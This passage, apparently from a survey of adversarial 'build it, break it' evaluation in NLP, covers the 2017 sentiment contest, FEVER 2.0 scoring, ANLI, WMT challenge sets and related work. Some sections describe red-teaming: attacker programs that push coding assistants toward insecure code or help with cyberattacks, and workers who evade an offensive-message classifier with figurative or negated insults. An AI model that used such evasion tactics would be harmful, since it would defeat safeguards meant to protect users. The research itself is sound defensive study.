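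The edit is narrow, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. All six systems labelled both sentences negative, and both sentences contain "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird". A system could interpret "just willing enough" correctly and still give more weight to those three words, as some human readers might. The "dumb enough" pair tests the same construction and has the same flaw, since "dumb" remains after the edit.

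More pairs could separate the two explanations. A breaker could use the construction in a sentence with no other sentiment words, for example by changing "The songs are too slow to dance to" to "The songs are just slow enough to dance to". A breaker could also keep "bizarre", "repulsive" and "weird" and add unmistakable praise. If a system still answers "negative", the leftover words are the likelier cause.

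Ettinger and colleagues contrasted the "willing" pair with one from Melbourne. The original says, as praise, that something "doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this". The edit swaps "this" with the other term, so the praise goes to the wrong side of the comparison. Four systems broke, but Ettinger and colleagues thought the change was too diffuse to show why. It alters the subject of the sentence, the order of the comparison and the neighbours of several words at once. Five of the six systems had also already misjudged the original.

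Systems can also fail on opposite sentences of the same pair, and either failure counts as a break. Utrecht took a description of an actor's "smoldering, humorless intensity that's unnerving", labelled negative, and changed the last word to "hilarious" to make it positive. The bag-of-n-grams classifier and the Dynamic CNN classified both versions as positive, so they failed on the original. The sentence-based CNN and the RNTN classified both as negative, so they failed on the edit.

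Correct answers should be interpreted with the same caution. Ohio State changed "fresh new work" to "dull new work" in a sentence about what a horror director can achieve, and gave sarcasm as the reason. The sentence-based CNN and the RNTN classified both versions correctly. They may have detected sarcasm, but the word "dull" alone would have been enough to classify the edited version correctly.

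Some breaks may result from how a system processes its input rather than how it handles language. Utrecht added the grade "A+" to a review that began "Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense", and every system got it wrong. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspected that the systems discarded such characters before processing the text. The same may be true of the quotation marks Ohio State put around "terrific". If a system strips out punctuation, the two sentences become identical and get the same answer, which is a break by definition. A small change to the input processing would fix this, and the break would not show whether the system could learn to recognise sarcasm.

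### How many pairs a conclusion needs

A system that flips a coin for every sentence gets exactly one member of a pair right half the time, so a break in one system is very weak evidence. Breaks in six systems on the same pair are stronger evidence, but weaker than six independent failures would be, because the contest's systems tended to fail together.

More pairs of the same kind help more than extra systems. Suppose a breaker writes *n* pairs for a construction and all of them break a system. Treating the pairs as a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true break rate has this lower limit:

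lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit is 16% for two pairs and 83% for 20 pairs. Ohio State had only two pairs with ironic quotation marks. Both broke all six systems, but for any one system that result is compatible with a true rate between 16% and 100%. Ettinger and colleagues also wanted several pairs for each phenomenon, but the pool of supplied sentences was too small to provide them.

Templates can ease the shortage of examples. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tests models on "let alone" and three similar constructions with sentences such as "We couldn't cook a bad meal, let alone a great one." For the scale from good to bad, 112 combinations of verb, adjective and noun made sense, and each appears with all four constructions. Only two combinations suited the scale from bright to dim, so templates don't always produce many examples.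 Masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing words, scored at or near chance if they had fewer than 150 million parameters. Each construction was tested with so many sentences that a few odd ones could not have produced that result.

Templates don't make edited sentences sound natural, however, which was another of the Ohio State team's worries. The team changed "he has not quite brought it off" to "has quite brought it off", and four systems misjudged the result. The team said that "not quite" is a common expression, but that many readers find "quite" without the negation archaic or pretentious. The systems may have missed the lost negation, or they may have failed because hardly anyone writes the new phrase. Asking people to pick out the edited sentence from each pair would have given some idea of how often the edits sounded unnatural.

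### The same kinds of edit on newer models

Recent language models still make errors on negation and implied meaning, but the better models now handle at least some forms of sarcasm almost perfectly. These results come from tests on other kinds of text, not the contest's film reviews.

Yoon and colleagues, who found models giving the same answer to a question and its negated version, also looked for the cause inside the models. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, adding a negation shifted the internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. When they subtracted that shift from the negated question's internal state, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. An intervention like this gives better evidence of a cause than a break does, because it changes one part of the computation and leaves the text unchanged.

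They concluded that negation works by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favourite alternative, such as "Paris" for a capital city. The suppression can be too weak when the model strongly favours the original answer. This fits their finding that the more confident a model was in an answer, the more likely it was to repeat it after the negation. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right type, such as another city.

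The form of the negation may matter too. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) separated negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless", from single words such as "not" and longer expressions such as "no longer". BERT-large, a much older model, did about equally well on questions involving prefixes and suffixes (47.0%) and single words (46.9%), and slightly worse on the longer expressions (44.6%). Extra training on passages with negative prefixes and suffixes raised its overall accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for single words. The largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

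Mistakes with negation can matter in practical use. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models judged ethical decisions. The models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound negation.

Models vary widely in how well they detect sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) includes a set of posts chosen for hard-to-detect sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of them and GPT-5 Mini caught 99%, but GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model from the same family, caught only 4.6%. The two successful models also scored about 0.99 out of 1 on the benchmark's ordinary posts, which suggests they weren't simply labeling every post sarcastic.

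Irrelevant remarks, such as Ohio State's comment about the marketing, are harder to assess. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), one model gives instructions and another has to act on them. The listening models did fairly well with two instructions at once, but irrelevant instructions still caused failures. Some of those failures were unavoidable, because an irrelevant instruction leaves no correct move. In a film review, readers can at least conclude from a remark about the marketing that the reviewer disliked the film.

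*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) reversed the contest's method by keeping a sentence fixed and changing the situation around it. "Don't you feel cold?" can be a real question, or a shy guest's way of asking the host to close the window. On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, chose the intended meaning 67% of the time, while people averaged 88%. Arai and Ren had picked many of those items because models and people disagreed on them, which exaggerates the gap. More capable models have also come out since.

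In 2017, the contest's systems interpreted "I think it's a film" literally and missed the criticism. Some of the newer mistakes were the opposite, with criticism read into a sentence that had none. In one of the new items, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People read this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

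## Counting wrong labels against the attacker and adding a repair round

In the 2017 contest, breakers could earn points for mislabelled sentences, and nobody repaired the systems afterwards. In FEVER 2.0, a 2019 contest in checking claims against Wikipedia, the organisers judged the breakers' labels and marked down sets that contained wrong ones. They also added a third round in which fixers could repair the systems.

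### Checking claims against Wikipedia

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presented 185,445 claims that annotators had made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to settle it. If the answer is "supported" or "refuted", the system must also return the sentences that prove it. For example, a sentence naming Peter Yates as the director of *Bullitt* and Phillip D'Antoni as its producer refutes the claim that D'Antoni directed the film. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and, where required, the right evidence.

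*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest, in which builders submitted working programs for the organisers to host. The eight systems were the four best from a contest the year before, a baseline and three new entries. Twice a day, breakers could test 50 claims on these systems and get back every system's score. This gave them far more feedback than the 2017 breakers, who never saw how a system responded to their own edits.

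Each breaker could then submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. The organisers gave half to the fixers and kept the other half as a test set. Breakers could alter an existing claim or write a new one. The organisers scored each claim by itself, whereas the minimal pairs of 2017 had tied each failure to a nearby example that the system could handle.

### Potency and resilience

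The scoring method came from a trial in which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, tested several automatic attacks. A breaker's score is its potency:

potency(a) = c(a) × (1/|S|) × Σ [ 1 − f(s, a) ]

Here *a* is a breaker's set of claims, *S* is the group of systems under attack and |S| is the number of systems. The term f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system *s* on that set, from 0 to 1, taking the breaker's labels as correct. The sum is over all the systems. The correctness rate c(a) is the share of the breaker's claims that are valid, meaning grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. Without c(a), the formula gives what Thorne and colleagues call raw potency, the systems' average shortfall from a perfect score.

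A system's score is its resilience:

resilience(s) = Σ [ c(a) × f(s, a) ] / Σ c(a)

Both sums are over the breakers' sets. Resilience is an average of the system's FEVER scores, weighted so that a set with many invalid claims counts for less.

The trial showed how much the correctness rate can matter. One attack swapped words for WordNet synonyms, then translated the result into another language and back. It had the highest raw potency, 65.64%, but only 34% of a sample of its claims were valid, which reduced its potency to 22.32%. Unaltered test claims scored 43.46%. The best attack used handwritten rules, with a raw potency of 63.16% and 89.5% valid claims. The rules still produced bad claims sometimes. For example, one turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

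The formula reduces the reward for a wrong label but doesn't remove it. Suppose a breaker submits 100 claims, half of them mislabelled, and every system judges all 100 correctly. The systems fail on 50 according to the breaker's labels, so the raw potency is 0.5. Multiplying by the correctness rate of 0.5 gives the breaker a score of 0.25, even though no system made an error. The score would be zero if only the valid claims counted.

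### Equally hard sets with different scores

Three outside teams qualified as breakers, and the organisers added a set made with handwritten rules. Dividing each set's potency by its correctness rate gives the raw potency, and subtracting that from 100% gives the systems' mean score on that set. The numbers of test claims come from *DeSePtion*, by Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), who competed as the team CUNLP.

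| Breaker | Test claims | Valid claims | Systems' mean score | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.81% | 21.2% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.44% | 31.5% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.71% | 20.3% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.33% | 39.7% | 49.68% |

TMLab won and NbAuzDrLqg came last of the three teams, although the systems averaged about 20% on both teams' claims. The 15-point gap in potency between the two teams comes from NbAuzDrLqg's higher share of invalid claims. If NbAuzDrLqg had matched TMLab's correctness rate, its potency would have been 67.6% and it would have won narrowly.

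Raw potency also counts mislabelled claims as failures, so it could have made NbAuzDrLqg's claims look harder than they were. The organisers' breakdown by type of attack gives a rough check on the valid claims alone. The average system got 25% of TMLab's valid claims right and somewhere between 21% and 31% of NbAuzDrLqg's, so neither set was clearly harder.

Potency also needs a baseline, because the systems failed on many ordinary claims too. Their mean FEVER score on the ordinary test set was 58.3%, so a breaker who could have submitted ordinary claims would have had a potency of around 40%. NbAuzDrLqg was about 12 points above that baseline and TMLab about 27.

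Kim and Allan (2019), a team of two at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, report in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* that the annotators rejected 25.7% of their claims for a wrong label and 22.8% for bad grammar, with some failing on both counts. Many of the rejected claims were of one type. For example, Wikipedia says that Arnold Droz-Farny stated a theorem in 1899, but that it is not clear whether he had a proof. Kim and Allan wrote that he proved it in 1899 and labelled the claim "not enough information". The annotators accepted only 3 of the 20 test claims of this kind. Kim and Allan didn't know whether the annotators took the "not clear" sentence as evidence or had found something on another page. In either case, this looks more like a dispute over the guidelines than carelessness, but both lower the correctness rate equally.

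TMLab, a group at Samsung's research institute in Poland, used a program to generate most of its claims. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, adapted the language model GPT-2 to write sentences that mixed facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. Two linguists labelled the output and agreed on only 58.5% of it. Of the program's claims, 72.6% were refuted by Wikipedia and only 4.3% were supported. The team wrote 51 of its 155 claims by hand, mainly to bring supported claims up to a third of the set, using tricks such as double negation and comparisons of size.

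### Which systems held up

| System | FEVER score on ordinary claims | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

These figures agree with the breakers' results, unlike the percentages from 2017. The systems' average resilience is 28.55% when calculated from either this table or the breakers' table.

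Every system lost at least 16 points under attack, and the ranking changed. Papelo ranked second to last on ordinary claims but first on resilience. When Thorne and colleagues attacked the same system with handwritten rules in the earlier trial, it mostly answered "not enough information", which may explain its resilience. That answer needs no evidence, so a system that can't find the right sentences does better by falling back on it than by guessing.

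A third of the claims had the label "not enough information", so a program that always gave this answer, without reading anything, would have scored about 33%. Five of the eight systems scored lower, which weakens resilience as a measure of robustness. The 2017 contest had a similar loophole, since a system could avoid a break by getting both members of a pair wrong.

Small sets also have a large effect on resilience. TMLab's 79 claims together count slightly more than CUNLP's 501, and one TMLab claim changes a system's score by about a third of a point. Five such claims could account for Papelo's lead over UCLMR.

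### The attacks that nobody withstood

Two types of attack left all eight systems with a FEVER score of zero. One was a template that Kim and Allan called SubsetNum, with 38 valid claims in the test set. A typical claim is that Nerva, a town in Spain, has a larger area than Madhya Pradesh, a state in India. The intended reasoning combines three sentences to show that the claim is false: Nerva lies in the province of Huelva, Huelva covers 10,148 square kilometres, and Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252. A search using the words of the claim will find the pages on Nerva and Madhya Pradesh but may miss the page on Huelva, which the claim doesn't mention.

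The other was TMLab's paraphrase attack, which had only nine valid claims. The team rewrote facts from Wikipedia in wording borrowed from unrelated articles, so that searching for the claim's words would lead to the wrong pages.

The systems scored zero here because they never gave the right evidence, although they chose the right label for 43% of the paraphrases and 16% of the SubsetNum claims. The paraphrase result therefore reflects how systems search more than how they judge a claim once they have the facts. The evidence list can also be incomplete. Kim and Allan noted that many of their trial claims could be proved from several sets of sentences, and a system that found a set missing from the list would get no credit.

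CUNLP's hardest claims combined a chain of facts with a comparison of dates. One was that Indiana became a state during the lifetime of the territory's first governor. To check this, a system has to identify the governor, William Henry Harrison, and then compare the year he died, 1841, with the year Indiana joined the Union, 1816. Systems averaged 8% on the 24 valid claims of this type.

### A single repair

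CUNLP, which had also competed as a builder and a breaker, was the only entrant in the fixing round. It repaired its own system, raising its resilience from 32.92% to 36.61% and its score on ordinary claims from 67.08% to 68.80%. The repaired system would have placed second on resilience, behind Papelo.

The team made three main changes. It added a network that picks Wikipedia pages one after another, so that each choice can guide the next. It trained the system to select evidence and predict the label together, updating the label with each new sentence. It also added handwritten rules for dates, which convert a phrase like "3 years after 2009" to 2012 and compare that with the date in the evidence.

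Hidey and colleagues compared the system before and after the repair, using the half of their own claims that the organisers had released. On claims with altered dates, such as "4 years before 2005" in place of "in 2001", the FEVER score rose from 27.5% to 42.3%. On claims joined by "and", it rose from 17.0% to 40.7%. But on claims that needed facts from several pages, it fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, although the new system found the right evidence much more often. Hidey and colleagues suspected that the new system had learned a bias in the claims or labels instead of the relation between claim and evidence. On the chained date comparisons, the score was zero before and after the repair.

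The date rules worked well, but only on one kind of sentence. CUNLP had also designed the repair around its own attacks, and the team's own claims carried about a quarter of the weight in the final test. The 3.69 points therefore probably overstate how well the system would resist an unfamiliar breaker. Hidey and colleagues acknowledged that a system like theirs might need a separate fix for each new type of attack. The contest ended before anyone could attack the repaired version.

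### Repeating the cycle

In another 2019 experiment, the breakers attacked each repaired system again. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, worked on detecting offensive messages in conversation. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe.

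A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's prediction after every try. The points had no cash value. After 1,000 successful messages had been collected, the classifier was retrained on them and the old data, and workers attacked the new version. Dinan and colleagues ran three such rounds. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

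For comparison, Dinan and colleagues asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no classifier to fool, which they called the standard method. In samples of 100 messages each, annotators found profanity in 13% of the standard messages and in none of the first-round adversarial ones. Negation was more common in the adversarial sample (23% against 12%), as was figurative language (19% against 11%). Workers who couldn't get an insult past the classifier with a swear word apparently turned to phrases such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

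The table gives each classifier's F1 for detecting offensive messages. Each retrained version was trained on all three batches of its own kind of data. Each test set of new messages contains nine safe messages for every offensive one.

| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on standard messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
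| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, since every adversarial message had to fool the original classifier. The middle column is more informative because nobody had aimed the messages at the classifier trained on standard data, yet it failed on most of the later ones. The adversarially trained classifier did much better on these but scored about five points lower on the Wikipedia comments. It caught slightly more of the offensive Wikipedia comments than the original classifier did (86% against 82%), but 29% of the comments it flagged were safe, compared with 15% for the original.

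Some of the repaired classifier's advantage comes from being tested on messages collected the same way as its training messages. The classifier trained on standard messages likewise did best on standard messages. The workers' scores are better evidence, because they come from fresh attacks on each new version. Their average fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers also had to fool the original classifier, but this hardly explains the drop, since fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest version but not the original. The experiment did not include a live attack on the classifier trained on standard messages, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from having more data of any kind.

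In a fourth round, workers instead saw part of a conversation and wrote the next message. Their average score rose again, to 2.89. The three earlier repairs had covered single messages, but many of the new replies were offensive only in context. For instance, when one speaker mentions a love of reading, the other answers that reading the menu doesn't count. Retraining on the conversations helped, particularly when the classifier could distinguish the earlier messages from the reply. That version reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for the same design without the earlier messages.

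The menu remark could also be read as friendly teasing, and the study checked such labels less strictly than FEVER 2.0 did. Two other workers had to approve every safe message, but a worker could score a point with a message that only they had judged offensive. Some of the classifier's recorded failures may therefore be disagreements about what counts as offensive.

### Breakers and builders in translation

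The contest's vocabulary survives at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Since 2022 or earlier, WMT has invited breakers to find faults in the programs that grade translations. WMT's *Challenge Sets Subtask* page for 2022 credits the 2017 contest as its inspiration. Its example is a German sentence about a shampoo for dandruff. The word "Schuppen" can mean dandruff or flakes, and the breaker supplies one translation with each. A sound grader should give "dandruff" the higher score. If there are no ties, the organisers' measure amounts to:

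score = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

As in 2017, the unit is a pair of texts that differ in one respect, but here the grader only has to rank them. A grader that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly scores 0.6, and one that guesses scores about 0.

The 2026 edition still has three rounds, which WMT calls breaking, scoring and analysis. Breakers had until 16 July to submit their examples. The organisers added these to the main test sets, and the builders ran their graders on everything. The breakers then got their examples back with every grader's output to analyse. They could test any of three abilities: marking the errors in a translation, predicting a quality score, and recognising passages with no errors. Earlier challenge sets have covered African languages, very poor translations and empty strings. There is no repair round, although builders can enter an improved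 grader the next year.

A fault in a grader matters because developers use graders to decide which translation system is better. For example, *Hy-MT3*, a November 2026 report on a family of translation models, uses the average score from two large language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, as its main measure. If both grading models miss the same kind of mistranslation, the reported quality will be too high. A challenge set is one way to detect this.

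### A tournament with repairs between rounds

Amazon has turned the single sequence of rounds into a series of tournaments. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition among ten university teams, five attacking and five defending. The defenders built coding assistants that were supposed to stay helpful without producing insecure code or assisting cyberattacks. The attackers built programs to hold conversations with those assistants and try to make them fail, instead of writing the conversations themselves.

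In each tournament, every attacker met every defender, making 25 match-ups of 200 conversations each. Each conversation had up to five exchanges. Four tournaments produced about 20,000 conversations, of which 19,683 were complete. Between tournaments, teams studied the results and revised their programs, so every tournament after the first also tested the defenders' repairs.

Attackers competed only with other attackers for rank, and defenders only with other defenders. An attacker's score in a match-up was its success rate multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, so repeating one trick earned less. A defender's score was:

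score = average defence rate × (utility / 100)⁴

Utility measures how well the assistant still handles harmless requests, where 100 means no loss from the model that all defenders started with. Because the score uses the fourth power of utility, any loss lowers it steeply. A defender that stops 95% of attacks but drops to a utility of 90 scores 62, while one that stops 80% with no loss scores 80. An assistant that refused every request would stop every attack but score close to zero. FEVER 2.0 had no similar penalty for systems that fell back on "not enough information".

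Labels were harder to settle. A program first scanned the defender's code for vulnerabilities, and the attacker won if it found any. Goyal and colleagues accepted that the scanner would sometimes flag safe code, because checking each hit by hand was not feasible. Where the scanner found nothing, three people with cybersecurity experience voted. Of 3,900 such conversations, the attacker won 593, 369 of them by two votes to one. Unlike potency, the attackers' scores included no discount for doubtful labels. Goyal and colleagues expected random errors to average out over many conversations, which helps with the rankings but doesn't correct individual labels.

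The rankings changed considerably from one tournament to the next, especially among attackers. Goyal and colleagues think this was partly because a successful attack showed the defenders what to repair. They suggest basing the final ranking on all the tournaments, because attackers would have a reason to save their best ideas for the last one if only it counted.

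## Adversarial NLI: writing against a model that is retrained each round

Dinan and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair to strengthen one classifier. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used the same cycle to build a benchmark, usually called ANLI. Over three rounds, crowd workers wrote NLI hypotheses meant to fool a target model. After each round, Nie and colleagues set some of the successful examples aside for testing and trained a new model on the rest.

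### One hypothesis from draft to test set

A worker received a context (the paper's word for the premise) and a target label. In a published example from round 2, the context is the opening of a Wikipedia article on melee weapons. It defines them as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, worded in the instructions as "definitely incorrect" to make the task easier to understand.

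The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model immediately returned a probability for each label and predicted entailment, so the worker had succeeded. If the model had predicted the right label, the worker would have written another hypothesis for the same context and label. Workers had up to five tries in round 1 and ten in the later rounds.

Nie and colleagues also asked workers why the model had failed. This worker wrote only that melee weapons are not good for ranged combat, which explains the label but not the model's mistake. Others guessed at a cause. One had written that somebody "laid waste to" a journalist whom the context describes as assassinated, and suspected that the model didn't recognise the phrase.

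Two other people, the verifiers, then labelled the melee pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral. A third person broke the tie by choosing contradiction, so the pair was accepted. The vote for neutral is defensible, since the passage doesn't say how well a melee weapon works when thrown. Workers earned a bonus for every hypothesis that fooled the model and passed this check.

If two verifiers agreed on a different label, that label replaced the writer's and the pair went into the training set. If nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the pair. Hypotheses that the model labelled correctly also went into the training set, unverified. The development and test sets contain only verified examples that fooled the target model.

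### A fixed context and a new hypothesis

ANLI workers did not change the context and wrote the whole hypothesis themselves. Unlike the edited reviews of 2017, the melee hypothesis therefore has no original to compare it with. The model may have misinterpreted "ranged", or it may have predicted entailment because most of the hypothesis repeats words from the context. Finding out would require more hypotheses, such as "Melee weapons are good for ranged combat." The advantage of writing whole hypotheses was that ANLI workers could use any construction they liked, which the Ohio State team could not do with its pool of 521 sentences.

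The 2017 breakers also had only predictions on other sentences to guide them, whereas an ANLI worker could see whether a new draft had lowered the probability of the right label and keep revising in that direction. From round 2, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of the target model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. Writers could still exploit weaknesses shared by all models of that type.

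### The three rounds

The target in round 1 was BERT-Large. In rounds 2 and 3 it was a set of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor to BERT.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to guides and others |
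| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model, before validation | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Fooling rate, after validation | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Tries per verified example, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |

Retraining can't fully explain the fall in the fooling rate after round 1, because the target model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa. The cleanest comparison is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3, which used the same kind of text and the same kind of model. Between those two, another 45,000 training examples made RoBERTa slightly harder to fool. The fooling rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4.

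Validation removed 38% of the apparent successes in round 1 and 51% in each of the later rounds. The mislabelled share probably grew because the model had improved. When a model makes fewer real mistakes, writers' errors account for a larger share of its disagreements with them. A contest that accepted the writers' labels without checking them, as the 2017 contest did, would have counted about twice as many failures in rounds 2 and 3.

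### What the retrained models learned

The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each test set as Nie and colleagues added training data. Guessing would score 33%. All these results are from 2019.

| RoBERTa trained on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| The same, plus round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
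| The same, plus round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| All of the above, but hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

BERT-Large, the target in round 1, scored zero on that round's test set by design. The RoBERTa targets in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on theirs, well below chance. Each writer had faced a randomly chosen copy of the target, so the writers had evidently found weaknesses that the copies shared.

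Adding a round's training data raised accuracy on that round's test set by 24 or 25 points in rounds 2 and 3. But a model that never saw the contexts (last row) scored 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds. Reading the context added only about two points, so the gains don't show that the new data repaired the model.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the test sets were too hard for current models to do better than a model that sees only the hypothesis. They ruled out bad training data as the cause, because RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI. But the hypothesis-only score of 46.3% is 13 points better than chance, so ANLI's hypotheses contain annotation artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no better than chance on ANLI, so the writers had avoided the artifacts in those datasets and introduced new ones. Some of the 25-point gains may come from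 these new artifacts.

Some of the gain also depended on who wrote the test examples. Nie and colleagues kept one group of workers' examples out of the training data. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa did about equally well on those workers' examples and on the full test set. Training raised its score by 21 points on the full set but by 16 on theirs. The difference is nearly a quarter of the gain on the full set, though Nie and colleagues called it negligible.

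### Which reasoning fooled the models

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had one expert in linguistics tag all 3,200 development examples with the reasoning needed to reach the label, which took several hundred hours. An example could have several tags, and the table gives the share of examples with each.

| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
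|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and word meaning | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky language, such as implied meaning, reordering and wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Facts or plausibility judgements from outside the text | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

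A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about these broad categories, but on only 75% of decisions about the finer ones.

The large drop in numerical examples in round 3 came from the new sources of text. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs needed numerical reasoning, compared with 17.2% for news and 3.5% for fiction. Given the shares in the first two rounds, about 40% of round 3's 200 Wikipedia pairs must have been numerical too, so on the same kind of text, writers were still fooling the model with numbers as often as in round 1. Williams and colleagues suggested that the small drop between rounds 1 and 2 happened because the model had learned to handle numbers and writers had to try something else.

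The rise in basic inferences is better evidence that the writers changed tactics, at least from round 1 to round 2, when all the contexts came from Wikipedia. But the switch from BERT to RoBERTa could have caused the rise instead.

These percentages describe successful attacks only. If writers often tried numbers and rarely tried wordplay, numbers would have the higher percentage even if wordplay worked better. Williams and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that various models gave to the correct label. One RoBERTa model from round 3 gave it 0.52 on average for numerical pairs, 0.41 for pairs that depend on reference, and 0.44 or 0.45 for the other three categories. The researchers rated reference the hardest category overall. Within the outside-knowledge category, pairs that depended on a debatable opinion were the hardest for this model, and some of those may have no single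 right answer.

### How high a score is possible

The verifiers' votes show how often people disagree about ANLI's labels. Nie and colleagues report that verifiers agreed with the writer 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. These figures must describe accepted pairs, because agreement would be far lower if they included the many that failed validation. For an accepted pair, either both of the first two verifiers agreed with the writer or exactly one did. If the percentages count those first two votes, this follows:

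share of pairs that needed a third verifier = 2 × (1 − agreement)

That gives 28%, 31% and 32% for the three rounds. The same shares follow from Fleiss' kappa, which the paper also reports and which measures agreement beyond chance among the writer and the first two verifiers. So one of the first two verifiers rejected the label on nearly a third of the examples, as happened with the melee pair. A typical crowd worker taking the test would probably score 85% or a little less.

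Experts should do better. The expert in Williams and colleagues' study disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels and found roughly another 3% ambiguous, which would put the ceiling near 95%. This may be optimistic, because the expert was explaining labels already given, and accepting a label is easier than choosing one independently.

Some labels are also out of date. One hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The context mentions a 2004 film and the 1978 film it remade, so "entailment" was correct when the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that takes the current date into account should answer "contradiction", which would be marked wrong.

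Disagreement over labels in the older benchmarks suggests how similar disagreement might affect ANLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI answers by Llama 3.1 405B that were counted as wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. They could check the model's answers against ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per example for parts of SNLI and MultiNLI. ChaosNLI has no labels for ANLI, so it can't show how many of the remaining ANLI errors also involve ambiguity.

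### Scores since 2024

Madaan and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral base models, with up to 405 billion parameters, on round 3. Base models have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. None scored above 70%, even with several worked examples in the prompt, though larger models did clearly better than smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues also looked for overlap between the benchmark and the training data of two models they had trained themselves, and concluded that overlap had not inflated the scores.

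In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open-weight, assistant-trained models on round 3. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Best result with examples |
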